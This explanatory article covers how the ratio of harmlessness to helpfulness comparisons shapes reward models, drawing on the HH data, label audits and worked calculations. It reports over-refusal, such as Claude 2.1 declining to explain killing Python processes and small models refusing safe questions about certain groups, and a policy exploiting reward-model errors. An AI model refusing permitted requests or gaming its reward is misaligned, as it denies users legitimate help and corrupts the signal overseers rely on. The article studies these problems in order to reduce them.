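# The Ratio of Harmlessness to Helpfulness Comparisons in Reward Model Training Data

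## Reward models and the two kinds of comparison they learn from

A reward model is a language model adapted to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use these numbers to train a chat assistant, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through the release of ChatGPT in 2022. RLHF suits goals that people find hard to specify but easy to judge from an example, such as safe behaviour. Few people could write a rule that separates the questions an assistant should answer from those it should decline, but most can pick the better of two answers.

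Reward models learn from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a person preferred. In helpfulness comparisons, the preferred answer is the one that does more for the user, and in harmlessness comparisons it is the one that does less harm. The ratio between the two kinds affects whether the finished assistant leans towards answering or refusing. Whoever assembles the data must either choose that ratio or accept whatever the collection process produced.

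### How people's choices become comparisons

Much of the vocabulary, and a good deal of the data still in use, comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat window in which a paid worker writes a message and sees two possible replies, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters. The worker picks one, and the conversation continues from there, with a new pair of replies at each turn. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons.

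Workers did this under two sets of instructions. For helpfulness comparisons, they asked the model for help with any task that can be done in text, such as answering a question or editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, which is known as red-teaming, and marked the more harmful reply. The other reply was counted as preferred.

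Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers also rated how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally. A fairly clear preference about wording therefore carries the same weight in training as a very strong one about instructions for a crime. The labels are also noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time on average. A reward model trained on this data predicts which reply these particular workers would have chosen, which is narrower than predicting which reply is good.

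### From a choice to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. The labels contain no numbers, though, only choices. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests which, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, gives every item a hidden positive strength. The chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes:

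P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Training then adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. For a single comparison, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives one answer a score of 1.4 and the other 0.4. The gap is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time. The loss is about 0.31 if the label shows that people chose the first answer, and about 1.31 if it shows they chose the second. A gap of 2 corresponds to a prediction of 88%, and a gap of zero to 50%.

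A reward model's prediction of which answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave each prediction unchanged, so no particular score marks the point where an answer becomes acceptable or dangerous. A score also doesn't show why an answer did well or badly. A low score may mean that the answer was useless or that it was harmful.

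The two kinds of comparison go through exactly the same formula, and developers average the loss over all of them. This is where the proportion enters. Call the harmlessness share s: the number of harmlessness comparisons divided by the number of all comparisons in one reward model's training data. Then:

average loss = s × (average loss on harmlessness comparisons) + (1 − s) × (average loss on helpfulness comparisons)

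The share of harmlessness comparisons acts as a weight in the training loss, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. It is only a rough guide to their influence, however, because the size of each comparison's gradient on the score gap equals one minus the probability the model already gives to the correct label. A pair that the model gets right with 88% confidence has a gradient of size 0.12, and a pair that it gets wrong with the same confidence has one of size 0.88. Easy comparisons contribute less as training goes on, so harmlessness comparisons that make up half the data set may not account for half the total gradient.

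### How training uses the score

Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Anthropic's 2022 version used 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and 369,000 that a language model wrote to imitate good human prompts.

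The policy in this last step has no access to the human labels. It responds to the score alone, and the score is a stand-in for human judgement that can be wrong. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty:

total reward = score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of restraint in 2026. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point and did little to keep the policy from moving toward whatever the reward model scored highly. They thought it might be unnecessary.

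They also tested how long the reward model's score remains reliable as a policy is trained against it. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one and used the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the first model's errors. If a reward model overrates refusals, a policy trained against it can exploit that error by refusing more often.

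RLHF is now only one part of the training a model receives after its initial training on text, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. This removes the intermediate score, but developers must still decide how many comparisons of each kind to include.

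### What each kind of comparison teaches about a refusal

One opening Anthropic suggested to its red-teamers was to claim that the assistant had already given advice on getting away with a bank robbery and ask for a few more tips. If one reply supplies the tips and the other declines in a single sentence, the harmlessness label favours the refusal, which need not be a good one. Bai and colleagues judged that something like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on red-team prompts, since the model only has to recognise that the request is harmful.

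For an ordinary request, by contrast, a refusal can lose the comparison. Anthropic's instructions for the helpfulness task include a question about the cost of flights from Dallas to Atlanta, with several possible replies. In one, the assistant says it cannot search the internet and so cannot help. Anthropic rates this reply as good but ranks it below another that admits the same limit, recommends a search engine and adds that tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars.

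Nearly the same sentence therefore wins one comparison and loses the other. The reward model can in principle score it differently after each request because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer. Bai and colleagues suspected that a reward model trained on both kinds of comparison may do roughly this, first classifying the request and then scoring the answer accordingly. Requests that are easy to misclassify make this difficult.

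In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used the Bradley–Terry loss to train single-objective reward models, on either helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons alone, and mixed reward models, on both. Given a legitimate request about an email, the harmlessness-only model scored a refusal higher than an informative answer, apparently because it treated the request as a breach of privacy. The helpfulness-only and mixed models scored the informative answer higher.

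The two kinds of comparison are not perfect opposites, because helpfulness data can teach a reward model something about when to decline. In the flight example, the worst reply invents a fare of $317, and the bare refusal beats it. The helpfulness instructions also told workers that the assistant should politely refuse anything highly inappropriate. Red-team prompts, which workers wrote to provoke harm, offer far fewer chances to learn that declining was a mistake.

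That mistake, declining a legitimate request because it looks unsafe, is called over-refusal, or false refusal in some papers. Lambert reprints a well-known example from late 2023, in which a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a server. "Killing" a process is the standard term for stopping a program, but the assistant apologised and declined to give advice about harming processes or systems. A safe request like this one, with words or themes typical of unsafe requests, is called a borderline prompt. Lambert warns against blaming RLHF itself for the episode. Deployment settings played a part, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), and so did the balance between safety and other abilities that developers sought when choosing their data. He adds that such refusals have since become less prominent.

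Researchers measure over-refusal in different ways. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses the refusal rate on prompts that a benchmark labels as safe, and detects refusals with a program that searches the first 400 characters of each answer for typical refusal phrases. This measure depends on the benchmark's labels being right. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale of refusal severity and uses "over-refusal" only for the highest point, where the model turns down "even safe adjacent requests", lectures the user or ends the conversation. A brief, courteous refusal of a harmless question counts in full under the first measure but would fall somewhere in the middle of the second scale.

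### The HH data and how its share drifted

Anthropic's 2022 collection is usually called the HH data, for "helpful and harmless". Anthropic collected it in three stages, and workers chatted with a better model at each stage. The base set came from a model trained to behave as though it had a long prompt full of exemplary conversations. For the next set, Anthropic used rejection sampling, in which a reward model trained on the base data picked the best of several candidate replies, most often 16, to show the worker. The online set came from assistants trained with RLHF, which Anthropic replaced with new versions roughly every week for about five weeks.

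| Stage | Helpfulness comparisons added | Harmlessness comparisons added | Running total | Harmlessness share so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | 86,000 | 49% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 140,000 | 31% |
| Online | 22,000 | none | 162,000 | 27% |

The share of harmlessness comparisons fell from almost half to just over a quarter because the later stages of data collection, which gathered increasingly better answers to compare, put nearly all their effort into helpfulness. To get back to 49% at the end, Anthropic would have needed about 69,000 more harmlessness comparisons on top of the 44,000 it had, or it would have had to leave out about 72,000 helpfulness comparisons, including many of the best ones.

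Saying that a reward model was trained "on the HH data" is therefore ambiguous. Most of Bai and colleagues' own results rest on the first two stages together, where 31% of comparisons are about harmlessness, while their final assistants used all three stages. Tanwar and Atanasova report a data set of 161,000 comparisons, which is close to the full total, so its harmlessness share is presumably near 27%. They also count more than 28,000 downloads of the data a month and over 501 publicly available reward models trained on it, as of October 2026. Anyone who uses the whole set unchanged also adopts its proportion of harmlessness comparisons, which reflects Anthropic's collection schedule in early 2022.

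This proportion may be a good one, but we can't tell from the counts alone. Bai and colleagues varied the share in a separate experiment, but their data, models and users differed from those a team would have today. A team now has to choose its own share and needs a way to notice if it is wrong, preferably before the policy exploits the error over a long training run. If no share gives acceptable scores on both kinds of request, it may be better to train two reward models.

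## Labelling safety comparisons

Two data sets can have the same harmlessness share but contain different kinds of safety comparisons. For example, two teams might each build a data set with a share of 30%. The first team uses only requests for help with crimes, and in every pair a refusal is preferred to an answer that complies. The second team uses such requests for half of its safety comparisons. The other half are harmless questions that one of the two answers needlessly refuses, and the answer that helps is preferred. Only the second team's reward model is trained on safety comparisons in which refusing was a mistake.

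What a safety comparison contributes depends on the prompt, on the two answers available and on the question that annotators have to settle.

### The prompts

Anthropic's red-teaming workers wrote their own prompts. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of the HH data, used a clustering algorithm to sort these prompts into ten topics. Nine covered expected subjects such as theft, drugs, violence and racist language. The tenth held prompts that would not lead a model to produce anything harmful, including a question about whether time flows only forward. Another worker asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Each of these counts towards the harmlessness share as much as a request for help with a violent crime. Where the vaguer reply was labelled as better, the comparison trained the reward model slightly towards favouring evasive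 answers to harmless questions.

Prompts can also tie particular words to harm. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part of the HH data, while "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness part. To test the effect of this imbalance, Chehbouni and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train three small, older models on the full data. They asked the models safe questions about discrimination, changing only the group each question mentioned. The model built on GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the questions about African Americans and 88% about Hispanic people, but only 30% about young people and 20% about older people.

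The team next removed every comparison whose prompt contained any of 50 such identity terms, and trained the models again. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to test for over-refusal, the GPT-2 model's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. The OPT model improved by about five percentage points, and the Pythia model got about one point worse. Refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49% for GPT-2, so the filter made that model less cautious in general as well as fairer. The filter may also have changed the share of harmlessness comparisons in the data. The experiment therefore supports the view that prompt wording affects who gets refused, but it can't separate that effect from the effect of the mix of comparisons.

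A developer can take more control over the prompts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a data set of 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models. The researchers drew up guidelines and examples for each of 19 categories of harm, and asked for prompts ranging from minor to severe harm. Minor harm means people can recover without outside help, and severe harm means widespread, lasting damage that needs a national or international response. Unsafe answers are labelled by category and severity, so anyone using the data can check what a given share consists of. The HH data has no severity labels. Even a detailed list of harms doesn't supply innocent requests that look dangerous, so developers have to add those deliberately.

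NVIDIA did something close to this for Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model from December 2025. Its safety comparisons include safe prompts for which the rejected answer is a needless refusal, so some of the safety data push the model towards answering.

Two teams' reported harmlessness shares are hard to compare unless both say how they classify these pairs. Suppose a team has 10,000 comparisons, of which 3,000 concern harmlessness, and adds 1,000 of these pairs. If it files them under safety, the harmlessness share rises from 30% to 36%. If it files them under helpfulness, because both answers were safe and the label favors the more useful one, the share falls to 27%, even though the training data is the same.

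### The two answers

Annotators can only choose between the answers they are shown. To collect safety comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 assistant, Meta had annotators write mainly adversarial prompts and choose the better of two answers, each from a different version of the model. The annotators also recorded whether the answers were safe, which let Meta sort the comparisons into three bins.

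In 18% of the comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. These pairs train the reward model most directly to distinguish acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. They are less useful for teaching it which safe answers are better, because even a curt refusal beats a dangerous answer.

Both answers were safe in 47% of the comparisons. Annotators then had to choose on other grounds, perhaps preferring the answer that was better explained or less preachy. A reward model can learn from these pairs that some refusals are better than others, or that a careful answer to a sensitive question is better than no answer. This depends on the annotators' instructions. If annotators always choose the more cautious of two safe answers, these pairs will push the reward model towards favouring refusals.

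In the remaining 35%, both answers were unsafe. The reward model can learn degrees of harm from these pairs, such as that vague advice on a crime is less bad than precise instructions. This is useful early in reinforcement learning, when the policy may produce few good answers and training must distinguish between bad ones. But the comparison doesn't show that the preferred answer was also unacceptable, or that a refusal would have been better than both.

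Meta left out every comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reasoning that people would also prefer the safer answer. This makes the training signal more consistent, but it probably also tilts the data somewhat towards caution. In some of the discarded cases, the "safe" answer may have been a useless evasion and the annotator may have had good reason to prefer the other.

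The HH data came without labels of this kind, so Chehbouni and colleagues made their own. After reading 400 conversations to work out categories, they drew a random tenth of the harmlessness comparisons, about 4,200, and classified the reply that counted as preferred:

| The preferred reply was | Portion of the sample | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | It declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful |
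| Unhelpful | 44.5% | It was harmless because the model failed, for example by misunderstanding or repeating the question |
| Harmful | 43.7% | It won only because the alternative was worse |

Harmlessness comparisons make up about 27% of the HH data. If the sample is representative, the preferred reply is an acceptable response to a harmful request in only about 3% of all HH comparisons. Adding more harmlessness pairs of the same quality would raise the harmlessness share but would do little to increase that 3%.

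The exact percentages may be inaccurate because the researchers did the labelling themselves and looked at each conversation once. They also counted requests for more information as unhelpful, although such a request can be a sensible reply to an ambiguous message. Still, acceptable replies would be the majority only if the researchers had misjudged a very large number of conversations.

The effects were visible in the trained models. The GPT-2 model trained on the full HH data used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, against 0.1% for the version trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Some of these outputs apologised for not understanding the question, as one would expect if confused replies had often won comparisons. The researchers chose models without extensive safety training, and a current model already trained to decline politely might pick up less of this habit.

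The quality of answers depends partly on how a team generates them. For each prompt, Ji and colleagues first produced one good answer with the model's default settings, then ten more with greater randomness. They filtered out garbled text and kept answers that differed from one another. They report 32% less garbled or unclear text than in BeaverTails, an earlier data set from the same group. This kind of filtering leaves fewer answers that can win a comparison only because they are too garbled to be harmful.

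### The question annotators have to settle

Anthropic's red-teamers picked the more harmful reply at each turn because Bai and colleagues wanted them to be able to trick the model fully, which suited the team's other research on harmful behaviour. In early versions of the task, workers had to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke harm, which sometimes confused them and led to errors in the data.

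When workers mark the more harmful reply, the label is easy to reverse afterwards, but the conversation has already continued from that reply. Say a worker asks for help with a burglary, and one reply declines while the other suggests a way in. The worker marks the suggestion, so the next turn begins with an assistant that has already helped, and each further choice makes the conversation worse. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like, because the data gave little guidance beyond what to avoid.

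"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes an ideal assistant, the "hostage negotiator", that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. Training gives a model little reason to learn this when a bare refusal already scores well.

This limits what a team can achieve by changing the share of harmlessness comparisons. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful reply, the model quickly learns to refuse and then has little to gain from more of these comparisons, even if its refusals are crude. When Anthropic's researchers examined an early over-cautious policy, its answers to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range found in the harmlessness comparisons, while its answers to ordinary requests were still in the middle of the helpfulness range.

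Bai and colleagues therefore recommended that other teams have workers choose the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction, and planned to collect the best available replies themselves. They expected to need clearer instructions because of the earlier confusion. "Best" can also mean both safest and most useful, and annotators may disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

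### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, dealt with this by asking annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately for every pair of answers. In their example, a prompt asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Annotators choose the complete answer as more helpful and the refusal as more harmless. They also label each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. These labels record whether each answer is acceptable, which a comparison alone does not show.

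To test the benefit of asking separate questions, the researchers had annotators label answers from the same round of training with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on this combined label, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the questions were separate. Random choices would agree half the time. The researchers also checked a tenth of the work themselves. They approved fewer than 80% of the combined labels, after approving at least 90% of the separate ones.

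A likely explanation is that a combined question makes each annotator decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Some annotators may be stricter than others, and their disagreement adds noise to the data. With separate labels, the developer makes that decision later and can change it without collecting new labels.

Even with this improvement, annotators disagreed on safety about a third of the time, although they had been screened. Dai and colleagues chose 70 annotators from roughly 200 candidates, and all 70 had matched the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time in a test. The annotation team warned early on that workers might struggle to tell the two dimensions apart, and the researchers wrote two guides with examples.

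Every pair of answers gets one label of each kind, so pooling all the labels gives a harmlessness share of exactly 50%. For the serial-killer prompt, however, the two labels contradict each other. A single reward model trained on both with equal weight minimises its loss by giving the two answers the same score. Dai and colleagues avoid this by training two models, one for each kind of label.

Ji and colleagues collected both separate and combined labels, used them to train three models from the Llama family, and compared each trained model with its starting point. With combined labels, the model based on Llama 3 beat its starting point in 82.5% of comparisons on helpfulness and 86.8% on harmlessness. With separate labels, the figures were 87.8% and 92.5%. Separate labels also did better for the other two models, although in one case the advantage in harmlessness was only 0.4 points. The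 researchers used ordinary RLHF with the combined labels and Safe RLHF with the separate ones, so some of the gain may come from the training method.

### Errors in the finished labels

People sometimes choose the wrong answer even when the question is clear. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for such mistakes in all 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in the HH training data. For each comparison, they found 15 others with similar prompts and measured how a language model's confidence in the human label changed when it was given one of these neighbours as an example. They then paired each of the 8,500 most unusual comparisons with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether either label was wrong.

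Gemini found a faulty label in 41% of these pairs, for a total of 3,873 distinct comparisons with faulty labels. The search covered only suspicious cases, so this total is not an estimate of all the errors in the data set. In a random sample of 1,490 comparisons, Gemini found faulty labels in 14.9%. The same rate across the whole data set would mean about 24,000 faulty labels.

Some of the errors push the model towards harm and others towards refusal. In one case from the test data, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The preferred reply suggests trying to drive as a test, and the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber. Anthropic's reversed question may have contributed to cases like this, since a red-teamer who marks the better reply by mistake produces this kind of label. In other cases, workers preferred a reply that refused a safe request or asked the user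 an unnecessary question over one that answered directly, which trains the model to over-refuse.

It is uncertain how many of these are real errors. Only one language model judged the training data, and its instructions gave "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of a guideline to follow, so it may have been more likely to fault a risky answer than a needless refusal. In the test data, Gemini found 191 errors. Song and colleagues then asked models from two other companies to judge the same pairs, and all three models agreed on only 38 of those errors.

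Correcting the labels helped a little. The researchers reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 comparisons in which they considered both labels wrong. A model trained on the corrected data agreed with the human labels in the original test data 68.96% of the time, compared with 68.45% for a model trained on the uncorrected data. The gain may have been small partly because correct labels already outweigh many of the faulty ones. During training on the uncorrected data, the model agreed with only 41% of the labels that Gemini had faulted, compared with 71% of those in a clean sample. Another reason is that the correction reached only a fraction of the likely errors.

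Reversing a label also can't add a safe reply to a pair that lacks one. If both replies help with a burglary, either label will favor a reply that does so. For harmlessness, the poor selection of replies that Chehbouni and colleagues found is probably a more serious problem than the labelling mistakes.

Their audit also bears on how much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unavoidable. They surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that half mention the conflict as a drawback of safety, though it may partly result from crude objectives or poor data. Some of the conflict is real, because no safe answer can fully satisfy the serial-killer prompt. But refusing a harmless question because it mentions African Americans makes nobody safer, and better comparisons could reduce such refusals without changing the share of harmlessness comparisons.

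### Four pairs and their lessons

These invented pairs show what different safety comparisons can contribute.

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: "How do I hack into my neighbour's email?" | Declines and says that this is illegal | Explains how to steal the password | Don't help with this |
| Safe: "Write a birthday message for my boss." | Writes the message | Declines because the message is personal | Refusing can be a mistake |
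| Borderline: "What's the best way to shoot a model in low light?" | Suggests camera settings | Declines to discuss shooting people | Go by what the request means, even if a word in it sounds violent |
| Harmful, with two safe answers: the email request again | Declines, explains the harm and asks what has happened with the neighbour | "I can't answer that." | Some refusals are better than others |

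A reward model that scored every refusal above every answer would rank the hacking pair correctly and the birthday and photography pairs incorrectly. Its rule would not rank the two refusals against each other. Training on ordinary helpfulness comparisons would soon correct this, because refusals often lose in those comparisons.

Ordinary helpfulness comparisons would do much less to correct a reward model that favours refusals only when the prompt contains a word like "hack" or "shoot". That model gets the birthday message and nearly every other everyday request right, since few contain such words, but it gets the photography question wrong. A team could double its ordinary helpfulness data, lowering its harmlessness share considerably, and still have almost no comparisons that correct this error.

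## How the share changes a reward model's scores

Changing the harmlessness share can decide whether a refusal or an answer scores higher on some prompts, but it may make little difference on others, such as the photography question. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate why.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose every comparison sets a refusal against an answer that complies. The harmlessness share is s. A refusal wins a harmlessness comparison with probability a, and an answer wins a helpfulness comparison with probability b. If the reward model cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it can only learn how often refusals win overall:

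P = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that Bradley–Terry training recovers the preference probabilities in the data if some set of scores can reproduce them, and otherwise finds the closest fit. With only two answers, one gap always reproduces P exactly:

r(refusal) − r(answer) = ln(P / (1 − P))

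Let a and b both be 0.9. At a share of 10%, refusals win 18% of all comparisons and the gap is −1.52, so the answer scores higher. At 50% the gap is zero, and at 90% it is +1.52. At 27%, the share in the full HH data, the gap is −0.77.

The break-even share is 50% here only because the two kinds of label are equally reliable. The general formula is (b − 0.5) / (a + b − 1). If answers win only 70% of helpfulness comparisons (b = 0.7) while refusals still win 90% of harmlessness comparisons (a = 0.9), the break-even share falls to one third. Noisier helpfulness labels can therefore make a reward model score refusals above answers even if the share of harmlessness comparisons stays the same.

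Even a small gap can matter once a policy trains on the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the formula for the ideal end point of training with a KL penalty. The formula implies that the odds of refusing rather than answering are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the size of the penalty. With λ at 1, a gap of 1.52 makes those odds about 4.6 times higher. With λ at 0.001, the value Anthropic used in 2022, a gap of 0.01 multiplies them by about 22,000. Real training stops well short of that end point.

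### When the model can recognise the prompt

Real reward models read the prompt, and its wording usually gives some clue to its type. Let q be the probability that this clue is right. Among prompts that look harmful, the fraction that really come from harmlessness comparisons is:

s′ = s × q / (s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q))

Replacing s with s′ in the formula for P gives the gap for these prompts. A similar formula, with q and 1 − q swapped, applies to prompts that look safe.

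| Prompt | Gap at s = 10% | Gap at s = 50% | Gap at s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue to its type | −1.52 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Looks harmful, clue 90% reliable | 0 | 1.52 | 2.09 |
| Looks harmful, clue 99% reliable | 1.61 | 2.11 | 2.19 |
| Looks safe, clue 90% reliable | −2.09 | −1.52 | 0 |
| Looks safe, clue 99% reliable | −2.19 | −2.11 | −1.61 |

The share acts as a prior, the model's assumption about a prompt before it takes the wording into account. At a share of 10%, a prompt with a 90% reliable clue that it is harmful is as likely to be ordinary as harmful, because ordinary prompts are nine times as common in the data. Raising the share to 50% increases the gap from 0 to 1.52. If the clue is 99% reliable, the same change increases the gap only from 1.61 to 2.11. The share has less effect on clear prompts because their gap is already close to 2.20, the maximum in this example, where refusals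 win only 90% of harmlessness comparisons.

"Ambiguous" here means ambiguous to the reward model. The photography question is clear to most people, but the reward model treats it as clearly harmful if words like "shoot" correctly indicate harm 99% of the time in the training data. Starting from a share of 50%, doubling the ordinary helpfulness data lowers the gap only from 2.11 to 2.03, so the refusal still scores much higher. Comparisons with safe uses of the word would help more, because they make the word a poor clue and training then has to rely on a better one.

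Better recognition helps with both kinds of prompt. At a share of 50%, improving the clue from 90% to 99% raises the gap for harmful-looking prompts from 1.52 to 2.11 and lowers the gap for safe-looking ones from −1.52 to −2.11. Changing the share moves both gaps in the same direction, so it helps with one kind of prompt and hurts with the other.

It is hard to say how reliable the clues are for a real reward model. Bai and colleagues measured how far a language model's internal activity on a prompt was from its usual activity on helpfulness prompts. In their best model, which had seen no red-team prompts for this purpose, a random red-team prompt was further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples to learn from, the figure was 94% for the largest model and 86% for a model with only 13 million parameters. These figures don't measure q, and a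 reward model trained on tens of thousands of red-team comparisons should do better. Larger models separated the prompts more reliably, which may be why the choice of share affects them less.

The HH data probably makes the task look easier than it is. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the topics in the two halves and found only one in common, general talk between workers and the assistant. The helpfulness half covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness half covered digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. A reward model can do well on such data by recognising the topic, but that won't help it with an innocent question about alcohol.

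### What the calculation leaves out

Real comparisons rarely pair a refusal with a compliant answer, as Meta's safety data in *Llama 2* (2023) and the HH audit both show. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers teach the reward model other distinctions and may barely affect the gap between its scores for refusing and complying.

The share that matters for this gap may therefore be very different from the one a team reports. Suppose harmlessness comparisons make up 27% of a data set, and 18% of them pair a refusal with an answer, while only 2% of the helpfulness comparisons do. Harmlessness comparisons would then make up 77% of all the pairs that contain a refusal and an answer. A team could count such pairs in its own data before deciding that its harmlessness share is low.

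The calculation also assumes that the model has unlimited data and can fit each gap freely. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so comparisons about spelling or cooking can also shift its scores for refusals. Its gaps may also be narrower than the formula predicts. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted people's choices with about the right confidence, while those trained on both kinds of comparison were slightly under-confident.

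### Loss weights and the effective share

A team can also change the balance without collecting or discarding any data, by multiplying the loss on harmlessness comparisons by a weight w. Bai and colleagues tried this with weights from 1 to 10:

total loss = helpfulness loss + w × harmlessness loss

The effect depends on how the two losses are calculated. If each is a sum over its comparisons, then with H harmlessness comparisons and U helpfulness comparisons:

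effective share = w × H / (w × H + U)

If each loss is instead an average over its own set, the sizes of the sets cancel out and the effective share is w / (w + 1). The first two stages of the HH data contain 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, which gives:

| Weight on harmlessness | Effective share, losses summed | Effective share, losses averaged per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 50% |
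| 2 | 48% | 67% |
| 3 | 58% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 80% |
| 10 | 82% | 91% |

Anthropic's formula could mean either summing the losses over all comparisons or averaging them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum seems more likely, because the researchers introduced weights to make up for having fewer harmlessness comparisons, and separate averages would already have done that. Anyone copying a weight from another team needs to know which version that team used, because on this data the two kinds of comparison count equally at a weight of about 2.2 with summed losses but at 1 with averages.

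Giving harmlessness comparisons a weight of 10 makes each one count ten times as much, including any that are mislabeled, but it adds no new prompts or better answers.

The effect of a weight may also fade during long training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested image classifiers and found that, after many passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on how often the network predicted each class. Removing some examples from one class had a lasting effect. A flexible network can eventually fit every training example, whatever its weight. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated such experiments and reached a similar conclusion.

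This is probably a smaller problem for reward models, which are often trained for a single pass. Bai and colleagues usually made one pass through the data, and so did Meta, which had found that longer training could lead to overfitting. A network also can't fit two contradictory labels for the same pair, so the weights still matter for such pairs. If a team trains for many passes, though, a weight of 10 is unlikely to have the same effect as an 82% share of real comparisons.

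### What one score learns from two criteria

An ordinary reward model's input contains a prompt and an answer, but not whether the annotator judged helpfulness or harmlessness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. The annotator's identity is another example.

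With hidden context, a reward model that gives each answer a single score ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the model can assign any scores. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer must equal its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by real win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

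Say a user asks how to pick a lock, and the data contain three possible answers: full instructions, a careful answer that explains how locks work and suggests a locksmith, and a flat refusal. Annotators judging helpfulness prefer the full instructions, then the careful answer, then the refusal. Those judging harmlessness put the careful answer first, the refusal second and the instructions last. With a harmlessness share of 40% among these comparisons, the average win rates are:

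- full instructions: 60% (60% against each of the others)
- careful answer: 70% (40% against the instructions, 100% against the refusal)
- refusal: 20% (40% against the instructions, none against the careful answer)

The careful answer gets the highest score, although the full instructions would win a majority vote against either alternative. In this example, the careful answer overtakes the instructions once the share passes one third. This may be a good result, since Borda count tends to favour compromises. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that Borda count can also favour bland answers over ones that some people strongly like and others dislike.

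The result also depends on which other answers are in the data. If a second refusal with slightly different wording is added, the careful answer beats that one too, and its average rises to 80%. It then overtakes the full instructions at a share of only one quarter, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a general weakness of Bradley–Terry training, and refusals seem especially likely to resemble one another.

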